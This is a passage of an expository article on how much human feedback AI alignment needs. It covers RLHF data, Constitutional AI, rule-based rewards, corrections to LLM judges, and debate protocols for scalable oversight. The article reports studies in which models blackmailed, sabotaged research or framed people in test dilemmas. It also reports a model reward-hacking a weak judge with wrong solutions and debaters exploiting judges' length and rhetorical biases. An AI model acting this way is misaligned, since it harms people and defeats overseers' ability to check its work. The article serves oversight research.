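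This is a worst case, and many tasks are easier. The proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (2025), adds up the communication needed for every pair of agents. But if 100 people only have to agree on an average rating, a coordinator can collect their ratings and send back the result in 200 messages. The framework also doesn't cover Carla's disagreement with the others, because she already has all the information and wants a different rule. Nayebi's agents all evaluate the same objectives and differ in their beliefs about the situation, so they can converge by exchanging information.

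A second result concerns two agents who differ only about a situation that has probability ν. If they learn about each other's beliefs by random sampling, they need on the order of 1/ν samples to discover the difference. Nayebi also constructs examples in which ν shrinks exponentially with the number of possible states, so that 10 states take about 22,000 samples and 20 states about 485 million. Real rare events need not follow that pattern, but they still take many samples to find when ν is small. Nayebi infers that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is inevitable in large environments, and recommends directing oversight at safety-critical situations rather than covering everything evenly. However, the theorem shows only that sampling misses rare differences, and whether a system exploits them depends on how it searches.

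### Ten million labels?

*The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues, 2025) describes a trilemma in reinforcement learning from human feedback, arguing that no method can at once represent diverse values accurately, stay robust to attacks and changed conditions, and keep data and computing needs manageable. According to the abstract, developers collect 10³ to 10⁴ samples from similar annotators, while true global representation takes 10⁷ to 10⁸.

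The paper contains no derivation of the larger range, and its own definition of representativeness leads to a much smaller number. The definition requires only that the estimated average value of a policy be within ε of the true average over the population. If values lie between 0 and 1, then by Hoeffding's inequality 18,445 randomly chosen people are enough for ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, whether the population is a city or the whole world. Choosing among many policies takes more judgments, but the size of the population still doesn't matter.

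A stricter goal is to estimate the average for each of 1,000 cultural groups to within 0.01, with 95% confidence in all the estimates at once. This takes about 53,000 people per group, or 53 million in total. A developer who accepts an error of 0.1 needs a hundredth as many people. Estimating each group's average also comes closer to what people usually mean by representation, since an accurate global average can hide the fact that one group finds the policy intolerable.

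The lower range is also imprecise because Sahoo and colleagues use similar figures for the number of annotators and the number of comparisons, though one annotator may supply hundreds of comparisons. Some projects collect far more data, such as the roughly 100,000 crowdsourced labels in Google's baseline. Their stronger criticism is about who the annotators are, since even a million labels from people with similar backgrounds would not represent anyone else.

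Sahoo and colleagues' main theorem says that representing everyone robustly takes at least 2ᵏ operations, where k is the number of features that describe the context. This assumes that any context could be an exception that the others don't predict. If the rule has a simple structure, the number of labels needed grows far more slowly. For example, 100 yes-or-no features produce 2¹⁰⁰ contexts, but 2,290 correct labels were enough to learn a rule that combines such features with an error of 5%. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their worst-case reasoning may overstate the number of operations needed in particular settings.

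### Rankings that do not line up

Combining several people's preferences can produce a ranking that contradicts itself. Suppose three people rank responses by length. One ranks them short, medium, long, another medium, long, short, and the third long, short, medium. Two of the three then prefer short to medium, two prefer medium to long, and two prefer long to short, so no single reward function fits all three majorities.

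Guo's (2026) doctoral thesis, *The Deterministic Horizon*, claims that even a tiny inconsistency greatly increases the number of comparisons needed to rank a set of options. Let n be the number of options, Δ the smallest reward gap between two of them, and γ the largest departure of any choice probability from the Bradley-Terry model (γ is no longer the discount factor). With γ = 0, ranking the options takes on the order of n log n / Δ² comparisons. According to the thesis, any γ above 0 raises this to at least the order of n²/γ².

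The claimed bound cannot hold for very small γ, because the required number of comparisons would then increase as people become more consistent. With 100 options and Δ = 0.1, about 46,000 comparisons are enough if γ = 0, ignoring constants. If every choice probability then changes by at most one in 100 million, the chance that any of the 46,000 answers comes out differently is below 0.05%. The same method therefore still works, but the claimed bound would require 10²⁰ comparisons.

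The error seems to be in the last step of the proof sketch. Its estimate of how much information one comparison can provide leads to a bound of order n²γ²/Δ², which shrinks as γ shrinks. Guo also describes a threshold of about Δ/n below which the departure has no such effect, which contradicts the claim that it has this effect for every γ above 0.

The number of comparisons needed grows quadratically with the number of options when departures from a consistent ranking are large and follow no pattern. The learner then can't infer from "short beats medium" and "medium beats long" that short beats long, so it has to ask about all 4,950 pairs of 100 options. If people favor one option in each pair by 60% to 40%, finding the majority takes up to 150 answers per pair, or up to about 740,000 in total. A constraint requires only knowing which options are allowed, not a full ranking, so people can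 instead label each option directly as allowed or forbidden. With 150 labels per option, that takes 15,000 labels.

### Whose objection is enough

Even if developers learned everyone's preferences perfectly, they would still have to choose how to combine them. In the offensive-reply example, a majority vote allows the reply, while the average reward and the max-min rule both reject it. If the minority valued it at −3 instead of −10, the average would also allow it, at 0.6 against 0.5, and only the max-min rule would reject it. Shirali and colleagues call the choice between such rules a social and policy question rather than a purely technical one.

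Averaging also requires a common scale for the strength of people's objections, and the Bradley-Terry model measures that strength by how consistently they answer. A careful evaluator who rejects the schoolyard 99% of the time appears to object by 4.6 points. A hurried evaluator with the same opinion, who rejects it 73% of the time, appears to object by 1 point. Averaging the two would give the careful evaluator more than four times as much influence.

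Another option is to forbid an action when a set share of people consider it forbidden. If that threshold is 10% and 30% of people object, asking 38 randomly chosen people is enough to establish with 95% confidence that objectors exceed the threshold. If 12% object, it takes 3,745. Giving a veto to any group that makes up at least 1% of the population means asking at least 299 people to have a 95% chance of including one member. If people answer by mistake more than 1% of the time, the developers also have to question each apparent objector again. Giving every individual a veto would mean asking everyone. These numbers all depend on the threshold, so someone first has to decide whether it should be half the population, a tenth of it or one person.

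## Written rules and model-generated labels

Once someone has decided what a constraint should be, they can write it down. A written rule eliminates candidate rules before the learner sees any examples, so one sentence can replace many labels.

### A sentence in place of labels

In the city with 20 zones, each zone could be open or closed, so there were 2²⁰ candidate rules. Suppose five zones contain a school, and the robot's owner writes, "Every zone without a school is open." This settles 15 zones. The owner may still want to open some of the school zones, so 2⁵, or 32, candidates remain. The bound for a finite list of rules, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/ε, then gives (3.47 + 3.00)/0.01, or 647 labels for an error of 1% with 95% confidence, compared with 1,686 without the owner's sentence.

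The sentence divides the number of candidates by about 33,000 but the number of labels needed by only 2.6, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the number of candidates. The bound also still includes the factor of 1/ε, so for an error of 0.01%, the learner needs about 65,000 random labels to choose among 32 rules. A learner that can pick its own questions benefits more, since it can ask about only the five school zones and needs 5 answers instead of 20.

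All of this assumes the sentence is right. Suppose the owner forgot about a nursery in one of the other 15 zones and would want that zone closed. If 3% of trips go there, every remaining candidate is wrong about those trips, so no number of labels can bring the error below 3%. But a random sample of 100 cases has a 95% chance of including a trip to that zone, and a correct label for that trip would contradict all 32 candidates and reveal the mistake. The owner therefore needs some labels to check the rule, even if the learner needs few to fill in the details.

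### Principles for language models

Because language models can apply written rules to new cases, people can write the principles and leave most of the labeling to a model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used this approach to train an assistant at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, without human labels for harmful replies:

1. A model trained only to be helpful answers prompts that try to provoke harmful replies.
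2. The model criticizes its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and rewrites it. It does this four times.
3. The developers train a new model on the rewritten answers.
4. The new model gives two answers to each prompt, and another model judges which is better according to a random principle.
5. The developers fit a preference model to these judgments and use it as the reward for further training.

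There were 16 principles for rewriting responses and 16 for comparing them. A model used the comparison principles to label 182,831 comparisons about harmlessness. Sixteen principles can replace that many human labels only because the model has already learned from other text what words like "harmful" usually mean.

The project still used a lot of human work. People supplied 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness, wrote 42,496 of the harmful prompts, and made about 18,400 further comparisons to test the models. The testers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. Part of this advantage probably came from a change in instructions. The testers preferred replies that explained a refusal, whereas the people who gave the older labels had probably favored evasive ones.

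Too much training made the assistant harsh or made it add stock phrases telling users they were valued. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreactions seemed to help, without new human labels.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI argued in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024) that general principles of this kind leave the model too much discretion. They split a detailed policy into statements that are either true or false of a reply, such as that it contains a short apology or that it criticizes the user. A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and a weighted sum of about 20 of these probabilities goes into the reward. About 300 prompts per category, each with four model-written replies, were enough to fit so few weights. The researchers labeled 518 replies by hand to tune the grader's instructions.

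The baseline used human ratings of four replies to each of about 6,700 prompts, or roughly 27,000 ratings. People then judged the results without knowing which model had written each reply.

| Safety training | Replies free of disallowed content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human ratings | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score, which weights them equally. Rule-based rewards score 97.1 and human ratings 91.7. For a hard constraint, though, the first column matters more, and human ratings did better on it. Rule-based rewards also need a capable grader. Accuracy on the 518 replies rose from 44% with the smallest grader to 94% with the largest, and even the 94% may be too high because the researchers had tuned the instructions on the same replies.

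### When the instructions run out

Detailed rules help only in situations their writers anticipated. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the others are avoiding harm, honesty and openness, supporting people's ability to choose for themselves, and care for those affected. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment "in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The revision drops much of the detailed style guidance but keeps firm safety boundaries, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic had moved in the same direction by January. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) notes that Claude's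 earlier constitution relied more on explicit principles and guardrails than on judgment in each situation.

A general value applies to more cases than a specific rule but leaves more room for interpretation, so examples have to show which interpretation is right. Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach the difficult cases. In terms of the bound, an example eliminates no candidates if every interpretation gives the same answer. Writing the values down also doesn't ensure that a model follows them. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI acknowledges its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec and is testing new training methods.

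In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested whether teaching a model the reasons for good behavior works better than only showing it the behavior. They placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could pursue its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. They then trained it on different sets of model-written text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

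| Training data | Tokens | Rate of misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0 | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the replies | About 30 million | About 3% |
| A larger set with ethical reasoning | 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misalignment on that test but not on separate automated audits. The advice data worked as well on the test with 1/28 of the tokens, and the model trained on it also had the best overall score on a broader audit. This may be because refusing blackmail in a hundred similar stories fits both a narrow rule about such stories and a general rule against harming people to reach a goal. Stating the reason for a refusal helps to separate the two rules.

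The quality of the replies mattered at least as much as the change in format. Claude rewrote each piece of advice to match the relevant part of its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without this step, the rate was 19%, worse than the 15% from the plain dilemmas.

In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In separate runs, the benefits of training on constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning. Since models wrote the training text, the token counts do not measure human effort. People mainly contributed the constitution, the instructions for generating the data, and many rounds of trying different datasets.

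Other evidence is less encouraging. In OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a model trained on documents about misaligned AI systems became less aligned in similar settings, but the effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason. On more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned systems scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned ones. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote for an Anthropic research team that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

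Lindsey's statement is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who tried many datasets and found some that transferred well to particular tests. Three million tokens were enough for those tests and that model, but the figure doesn't show how much data another constraint would need.

### Why a million model labels can share one mistake

A model can label a million cases for little money, but every label depends on how that model interprets the rule. Suppose the robot's owner writes, "Keep out of the schoolyard during school hours," and means to include the after-school club, which ends at six. The labeling model assumes school hours end at three, so it mislabels every case between three and six. If those make up 2% of cases, a learner that fits a million of the model's labels perfectly will still be wrong about that 2%. The error is systematic, like the one caused by the camera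 angle that made every evaluator overestimate the robot's distance from the fence.

*Constitutional AI* and similar methods change whose preferences the learner infers. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the preferences come from whatever does the labeling rather than from a sample of people.

Using several models can reveal some of these errors, because different models can interpret the same principles differently, according to *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (2026). If one model interprets school hours as ending at three and another as ending at six, the owner knows that the sentence needs more detail. Agreement is weaker evidence that the interpretation is correct, since models that learned from similar text may share a mistake. Shared errors also affect testing. Mu and colleagues used their grader's statements in both training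 and automated tests, and warned that the errors could be correlated, which is one reason they also had people judge the replies.

### Correcting the model with a human sample

A small number of human labels can measure a model's bias and correct for it. In prediction-powered inference, the model labels a large set of cases, and people label a small random sample that the model labels too. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the estimate of the violation rate as

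corrected rate = p̂ − (1/m) Σⱼ (Ŷⱼ − Yⱼ).

Here p̂ is the share of the large set that the model flags, and m is the number of cases that people label. Ŷ is the model's label and Y is the human label, and each is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a model reviews 100,000 trips and flags 8.3% of them. People then label another 1,000 random trips and find 50 violations. The model flags 45 of those violations and 38 permitted trips, for a total of 83. That is 33 more than people found, or 3.3 percentage points too high, so the corrected rate is 8.3% − 3.3% = 5.0%.

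If the human labels are right, the correction removes the bias on average, however bad the model is. The precision depends on how often the model and the people disagree. The table shows how many human labels would give the same precision without the model, assuming a true violation rate of 5% and a model that catches 90% of violations. The last column uses a refinement from *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026), which multiplies the model's labels by a weight λ in both parts of the formula.

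| Permitted trips the model wrongly flags | Rate according to the model | Value of 1,000 human labels, simple correction | Value of 1,000 human labels, best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5.5% | About 3,170 | About 3,610 |
| 4% | 8.3% | About 1,110 | About 1,840 |
| 10% | 14.0% | About 510 | About 1,330 |

With the simple correction, using the worst of these models wastes almost half of the human labels, so the owner would do better to ignore that model. Its labels become useful at the best weight, which is about 0.31. The developers have to estimate this weight from data, so the actual saving may be slightly smaller.

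The human-labeled sample must represent the same population as the large set. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (2026) uses this condition to show that the bias cancels. If people review only the trips the model flagged, they will find its false alarms but none of the violations it missed.

Very small samples can also leave a lot of uncertainty. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used the method to rank language models with correct labels for only 5% of the items. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the correlation between the estimated and true rankings was 0.77, but the 95% interval was 0.45 to 0.89.

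Prediction-powered inference corrects the estimated violation rate but leaves the individual labels unchanged, so a robot trained on the 100,000 model labels would still learn to avoid trips that the owner permits. To improve the labels, the developers can use some of the human sample to train the labeling model. *Fine-Tune, Then Rectify* (2025) studies how to divide a fixed number of human labels between training the model and correcting its remaining errors, and uses each label for only one of the two. Reusing the training labels for the correction could make the model look more accurate than it is, because it was trained to reproduce them.

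Rare violations are still as hard to measure as they were for the inspector. If one trip in 10,000 breaks the rule, a random sample of 1,000 human-labeled trips will usually include no violations. The sample can be used to estimate how often the model raises false alarms, but usually not how many violations it misses.

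## Debate and the number of human judgments

The bounds so far hold only if a person judges each case correctly, or is at least right more often than wrong. Someone who can watch a trip and tell whether the robot entered the schoolyard may not be able to tell whether its 10,000-line control program would ever send it there. If evaluators can only guess, a majority vote will not correct their mistakes, however many labels it includes. With written principles, a model can do the labeling, but someone still has to check how it applied them.

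Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018. In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers to a question, each tries to expose flaws in the other's case, and a person decides who won. The person doesn't have to work through the whole question if the debaters can narrow it down to a small point that is easy to check.

### From a million deliveries to one disputed step

Suppose the robot's log has a million entries, each showing whether one delivery crossed the schoolyard, and the budget allows 5% of deliveries to cross. One model, the proposer, claims that there were at most 50,000 crossings. A second model, the critic, disputes this. The debate then has four steps:

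1. The proposer writes down the running total after every delivery.
2. The critic points to one delivery where the total is wrong.
3. The judge looks at that log entry and at the totals before and after it.
4. If the entry and the totals don't match, the critic wins. Otherwise the proposer wins.

If the final total is false, at least one step must be false, because correct steps starting from zero lead to the correct total. If the proposer is honest, the critic has no false step to point to. The judge can therefore settle a claim about a million deliveries by checking one of them. A simple program could do this sum, but the method works for any calculation the proposer can write out in small steps.

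### How much the judge has to read

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, call this method cross-examination and measure what it costs the judge. Let f be a function that gives a yes-or-no answer for every input of n bits. The debate query complexity of f is the smallest number of bits, from the input and the transcript together, that a judge must read to answer correctly whenever the debater on the right side plays perfectly. (Nayebi's lower bounds also count bits, but those are bits that agents exchange to reach agreement.)

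If a circuit of s two-input logic gates can compute f, cross-examination needs at most

log₂ s + 3 bits.

The proposer writes out the value of every gate in a circuit of s gates. The critic then points to a faulty gate, using log₂ s bits, and the judge reads those bits along with the gate's output and its two inputs. Counting the crossings in a million-bit log takes about 5 million gates, so the pointer is 23 bits long and the judge reads 26 bits in total.

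No debate could do much better, because the judge must read at least 20 bits if the answer depends on all million entries. A judge who reads only 19, choosing each one based on those already read, has at most 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 places they might look, so some entries would have no effect on the verdict.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that debate query complexity grows only logarithmically with n for exactly the functions in the class PSPACE/poly. A computer can calculate these functions using memory that grows polynomially with n, if it also receives fixed advice for each input length. The class includes problems that may take exponential time to solve, such as finding the winner of many board games under perfect play.

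The paper concludes that a million-bit input needs only around 20 queries, however complex the problem is. This is too optimistic, because 20 is the minimum for any function that depends on every bit. The upper bound is 43 queries for a circuit with n² gates and 63 for one with n³. These numbers are still small, but they don't include the length of the transcript, which has millions of entries in the delivery example. The theorem also assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never misreads a bit.

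All of this is what it takes to judge one question. Learning which of the city's 20 zones were open took 1,686 labels, and debate doesn't reduce that number. If each label required its own 26-bit debate, the judge would read about 44,000 bits.

### Learning a rule from debates

That multiplication assumes the debaters already know which arguments the judge should accept, but in training they have to learn this. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) treats this as an online learning problem. The judge follows a verifier v, a function that turns a case x and a debate transcript into a verdict. The debaters know a class V of verifiers that contains v, but not v itself.

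A verifier validates a rule h if, for every case x, h(x) is the only verdict the proposer can guarantee, no matter how the critic replies. In each round, the proposer and critic receive a new case, the proposer predicts its label, and they exchange a fixed number of arguments. They then see the verdict but never the true label. A wrong prediction counts as a mistake even if the judge accepted it.

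The debate learning dimension of V is the largest number of mistakes an adversary can force under the following rules. The adversary chooses every case and every verdict, as long as at least one verifier in V fits all the verdicts. Afterwards, the adversary looks at the verifiers that still fit and picks the one that makes the most predictions wrong. Lechner and colleagues prove that this dimension equals the best possible mistake bound for two debaters who cooperate and don't randomize. The Littlestone dimension plays the same role when the learner sees true labels.

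The dimension limits how many mistakes the debaters make, but not how many verdicts the judge gives. With a dimension of 10, the debaters make at most 10 mistakes in 10,000 cases, but the judge still gives 10,000 verdicts, which come to 260,000 bits at 26 bits each. The definition also doesn't limit how much of each transcript the judge reads, so a rule that takes few mistakes to learn could still require a lot of reading.

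The number of mistakes also depends on how the debaters are scored. One of the paper's examples has a single case with an unknown label, and only one of two arguments proves that label. If the proposer uses the other argument, the critic's reply decides the verdict. A critic that minimizes its worst-case number of losses has no reason to try to win, because in the worst case it loses every debate. If it always concedes, there is a 1 in 4 chance that the proposer starts with the wrong label and the wrong argument and never corrects them, so the expected number of mistakes over 1,000 rounds is at least 250. If the critic's score counts only losses in debates it could have won, the expected number falls to at most 1.5.

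Even with this better score, opposing debaters can do much worse than cooperating ones. In another example, opposing debaters make mistakes in half of all rounds in the worst case, while cooperating debaters make at most one mistake in total. Lechner and colleagues suggest that training with cooperating models deserves more attention. But cooperation here means that both models are trying to learn the judge's rule, and developers use debate partly because they can't assume that.

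Wrong verdicts in debate can cause more mistakes than wrong labels do in ordinary online learning. For some classes, every learner must make on the order of kd mistakes, where k is the number of wrong verdicts and d is the dimension. Cooperating debaters can always keep the expected number to at most 16kd, which is 3,200 for d = 10 and k = 20. A learner that sees labels, 20 of them wrong, makes only about 44 mistakes at a Littlestone dimension of 10, ignoring constants.

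### Arguments that survive a few wrong judgments

One way to limit the damage is to forbid arguments that a few errors could overturn, as the protocol in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) does. Suppose a claim counts as true if most of 99 published papers are sound and support it. If the proposer says that 66 do, at least 17 of those must be wrong for the claim to be false, so a critic that picks one at random has about a 1 in 4 chance of finding a bad one. If the proposer says that only 50 do, one error would reverse the conclusion, and a random pick might have only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it. The protocol lets the critic win immediately by showing that an argument is this fragile.

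Fractional block sensitivity, written ρ, measures fragility. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1, and ρ is the smallest possible sum of the weights. With 66 supporting papers, each gets a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 3.9. With 50, each gets a weight of 1, so ρ is 50. The critic picks a sub-claim with probability proportional to its weight. If the conclusion is false, the chance of picking a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ.

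The proposer then splits the chosen sub-claim in the same way, and after d levels a person judges the remaining sub-claim. In each run, a false claim fails with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. For ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 1 in 64, so 191 runs catch a false claim with 95% probability. Each run needs at most one human judgment, whereas judging every sub-claim at the bottom of the argument would take 99³, or about 970,000 judgments. Li and colleagues also prove that if every step has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any protocol that can learn about human judgment only by asking questions must ask on the order of ρᵈ questions. In this example, 95% accuracy requires at least 58 questions.

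A conclusion that rests on 66 papers out of 99 can still hold if several of the papers are misjudged. But the proof treats the person's answers at the bottom as correct by definition, so it doesn't cover random mistakes. If the person misjudged 5% of sub-claims, an honest proposer would have only a 1 in 18,000 chance of getting through 191 runs without a loss. The developers would have to compare loss rates instead, about 5% for an honest proposer and at least 6.4% for a dishonest one. Telling these apart with 95% confidence takes around 3,000 runs, assuming the mistakes are independent and the developers know how common they are.

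### Debate as a source of reward labels

In the main experiments so far, the judge reads a whole debate instead of checking one disputed step. These experiments test whether opposing arguments help a judge, but not whether a few bits of human feedback are enough.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate as a way to label a stronger model's answers for training. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark, all with answers a program can check. A proposer solved each problem and defended its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker AI judge decided whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition, called consultancy, had no critic.

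The table shows the change in macro-F1, which averages a score for correct solutions and one for incorrect solutions, so a judge can't do well by always giving the same verdict. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had worked through the solution themselves.

| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 from adding a critic | Judge checked the solution, without and with a critic |
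|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +7.3 to +14.0 points, depending on the prompt | 99% and 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% and 91% |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% and 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% and 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% and 53% |

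Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's objections. In the last two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarize the critic's objections instead of checking them. Five pairs are too few to establish a general rule. Where debate helped, the critic's first message provided nearly all the benefit, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. On the programming problems, a second model defending its own solution didn't help in the same way, so the gain there didn't come simply from more computation.

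Training requires verdicts that reward honesty, and accurate verdicts do not always do that. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, point out that a judge who believes everything an honest model says will be accurate, but gives the model no reason to stay honest. They propose measuring how much more reward a model gets for arguing for the true answer than for the false one. If the judge believes the model with probability 0.8 when it tells the truth and 0.6 when it lies, the difference is ln 0.8 − ln 0.6, or 0.29. In a small demonstration with 100 questions and one AI judge, debate had the largest difference of the methods they tested.

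### Human judges and weaker AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran five experiments with a total of 507 people. The questions were about little-known scientific and technological developments, and about half of the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again.

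In the debate group, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single model argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started below chance, so random guessing after the debate would have raised its accuracy to about 50%. The 57.6% figure matches 53 correct answers from 92 people, and in a group that small it is not clearly better than guessing.

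Carro and colleagues also say the benefit transfers to related topics, but their data don't establish this. When the question after the debate was about a different part of the same topic, accuracy was 58.4%, compared with 50.6% beforehand. The 95% interval ran from 49% to 67%, and the test against chance gave p = 1.0 after correction for multiple comparisons.

If judges are right 57.6% of the time and their mistakes are independent, it takes up to about 260 judges per question for the majority to be right with 95% confidence. Small groups were more accurate than individuals. When each person's vote was weighted by their confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussion after the debate did not improve individual accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

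Results for AI judges were mixed. Without any instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 went from 85.3% to 79.0% (not a significant change), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Replacing human judgments with those of weaker models could therefore make the labels worse.

The gap in skill between judge and debater also matters. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) measures this gap in Elo, the chess rating system in which a player rated 400 points higher should score about 91%. In the paper's debates on factual questions, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading a judge. The paper also estimates how well a large gap could be bridged by a series of models, each overseeing a slightly stronger one. Every step must succeed, so five steps that each succeed 95% of the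 time all succeed only 77% of the time.

At a gap of 400 points, the estimated success rate was 51.7% for debate and between 9.4% and 13.5% for three other oversight games. Success generally fell as the gap grew. A judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, so the figure for debate is close to chance.

### Skilled debaters and biased judges

The theorems assume that the honest side argues as well as possible and that the judge responds only to the evidence. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested models that learn to debate through reinforcement learning. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model to solve mathematics problems and to criticize solutions, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the known answers to the problems only to measure the results.

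Without a critic, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Adding a critic kept the judge's verdicts reliable for much longer. Peak accuracy was 72.6% without a critic, 74.7% with one, and 77.3% when training on the known answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without a critic and training on the known answers.

This result depended on a word limit. In earlier runs without one, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every debate, because the judge favored length. With a judge biased this way, honest argument was not the best strategy. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but they also prevented critics from explaining complicated objections.

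Similar tactics can sway people too. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each judge one of 68 AI-written debates about who was guilty in a detective story. In 64 of the debates, one side used a rhetorical trick, such as unnecessary jargon, extra length or a logical fallacy. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2) toward the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. No single trick had a significant effect, and only 30% of participants could identify which side had used one. The researchers kept only tricks that changed the verdict of at least one AI judge, so ordinary debates might show a smaller effect.

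Judges were also right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. However, there were only four stories, and the speaking order within each never changed, so part of this difference may come from some stories being easier than others.

A shift of 8.6 points toward a false answer could cancel the benefit that Carro and colleagues found. Judges who are right 57.6% of the time would then be right only 49% of the time. Because the error would be systematic, adding more judges would make the majority more likely to be wrong.
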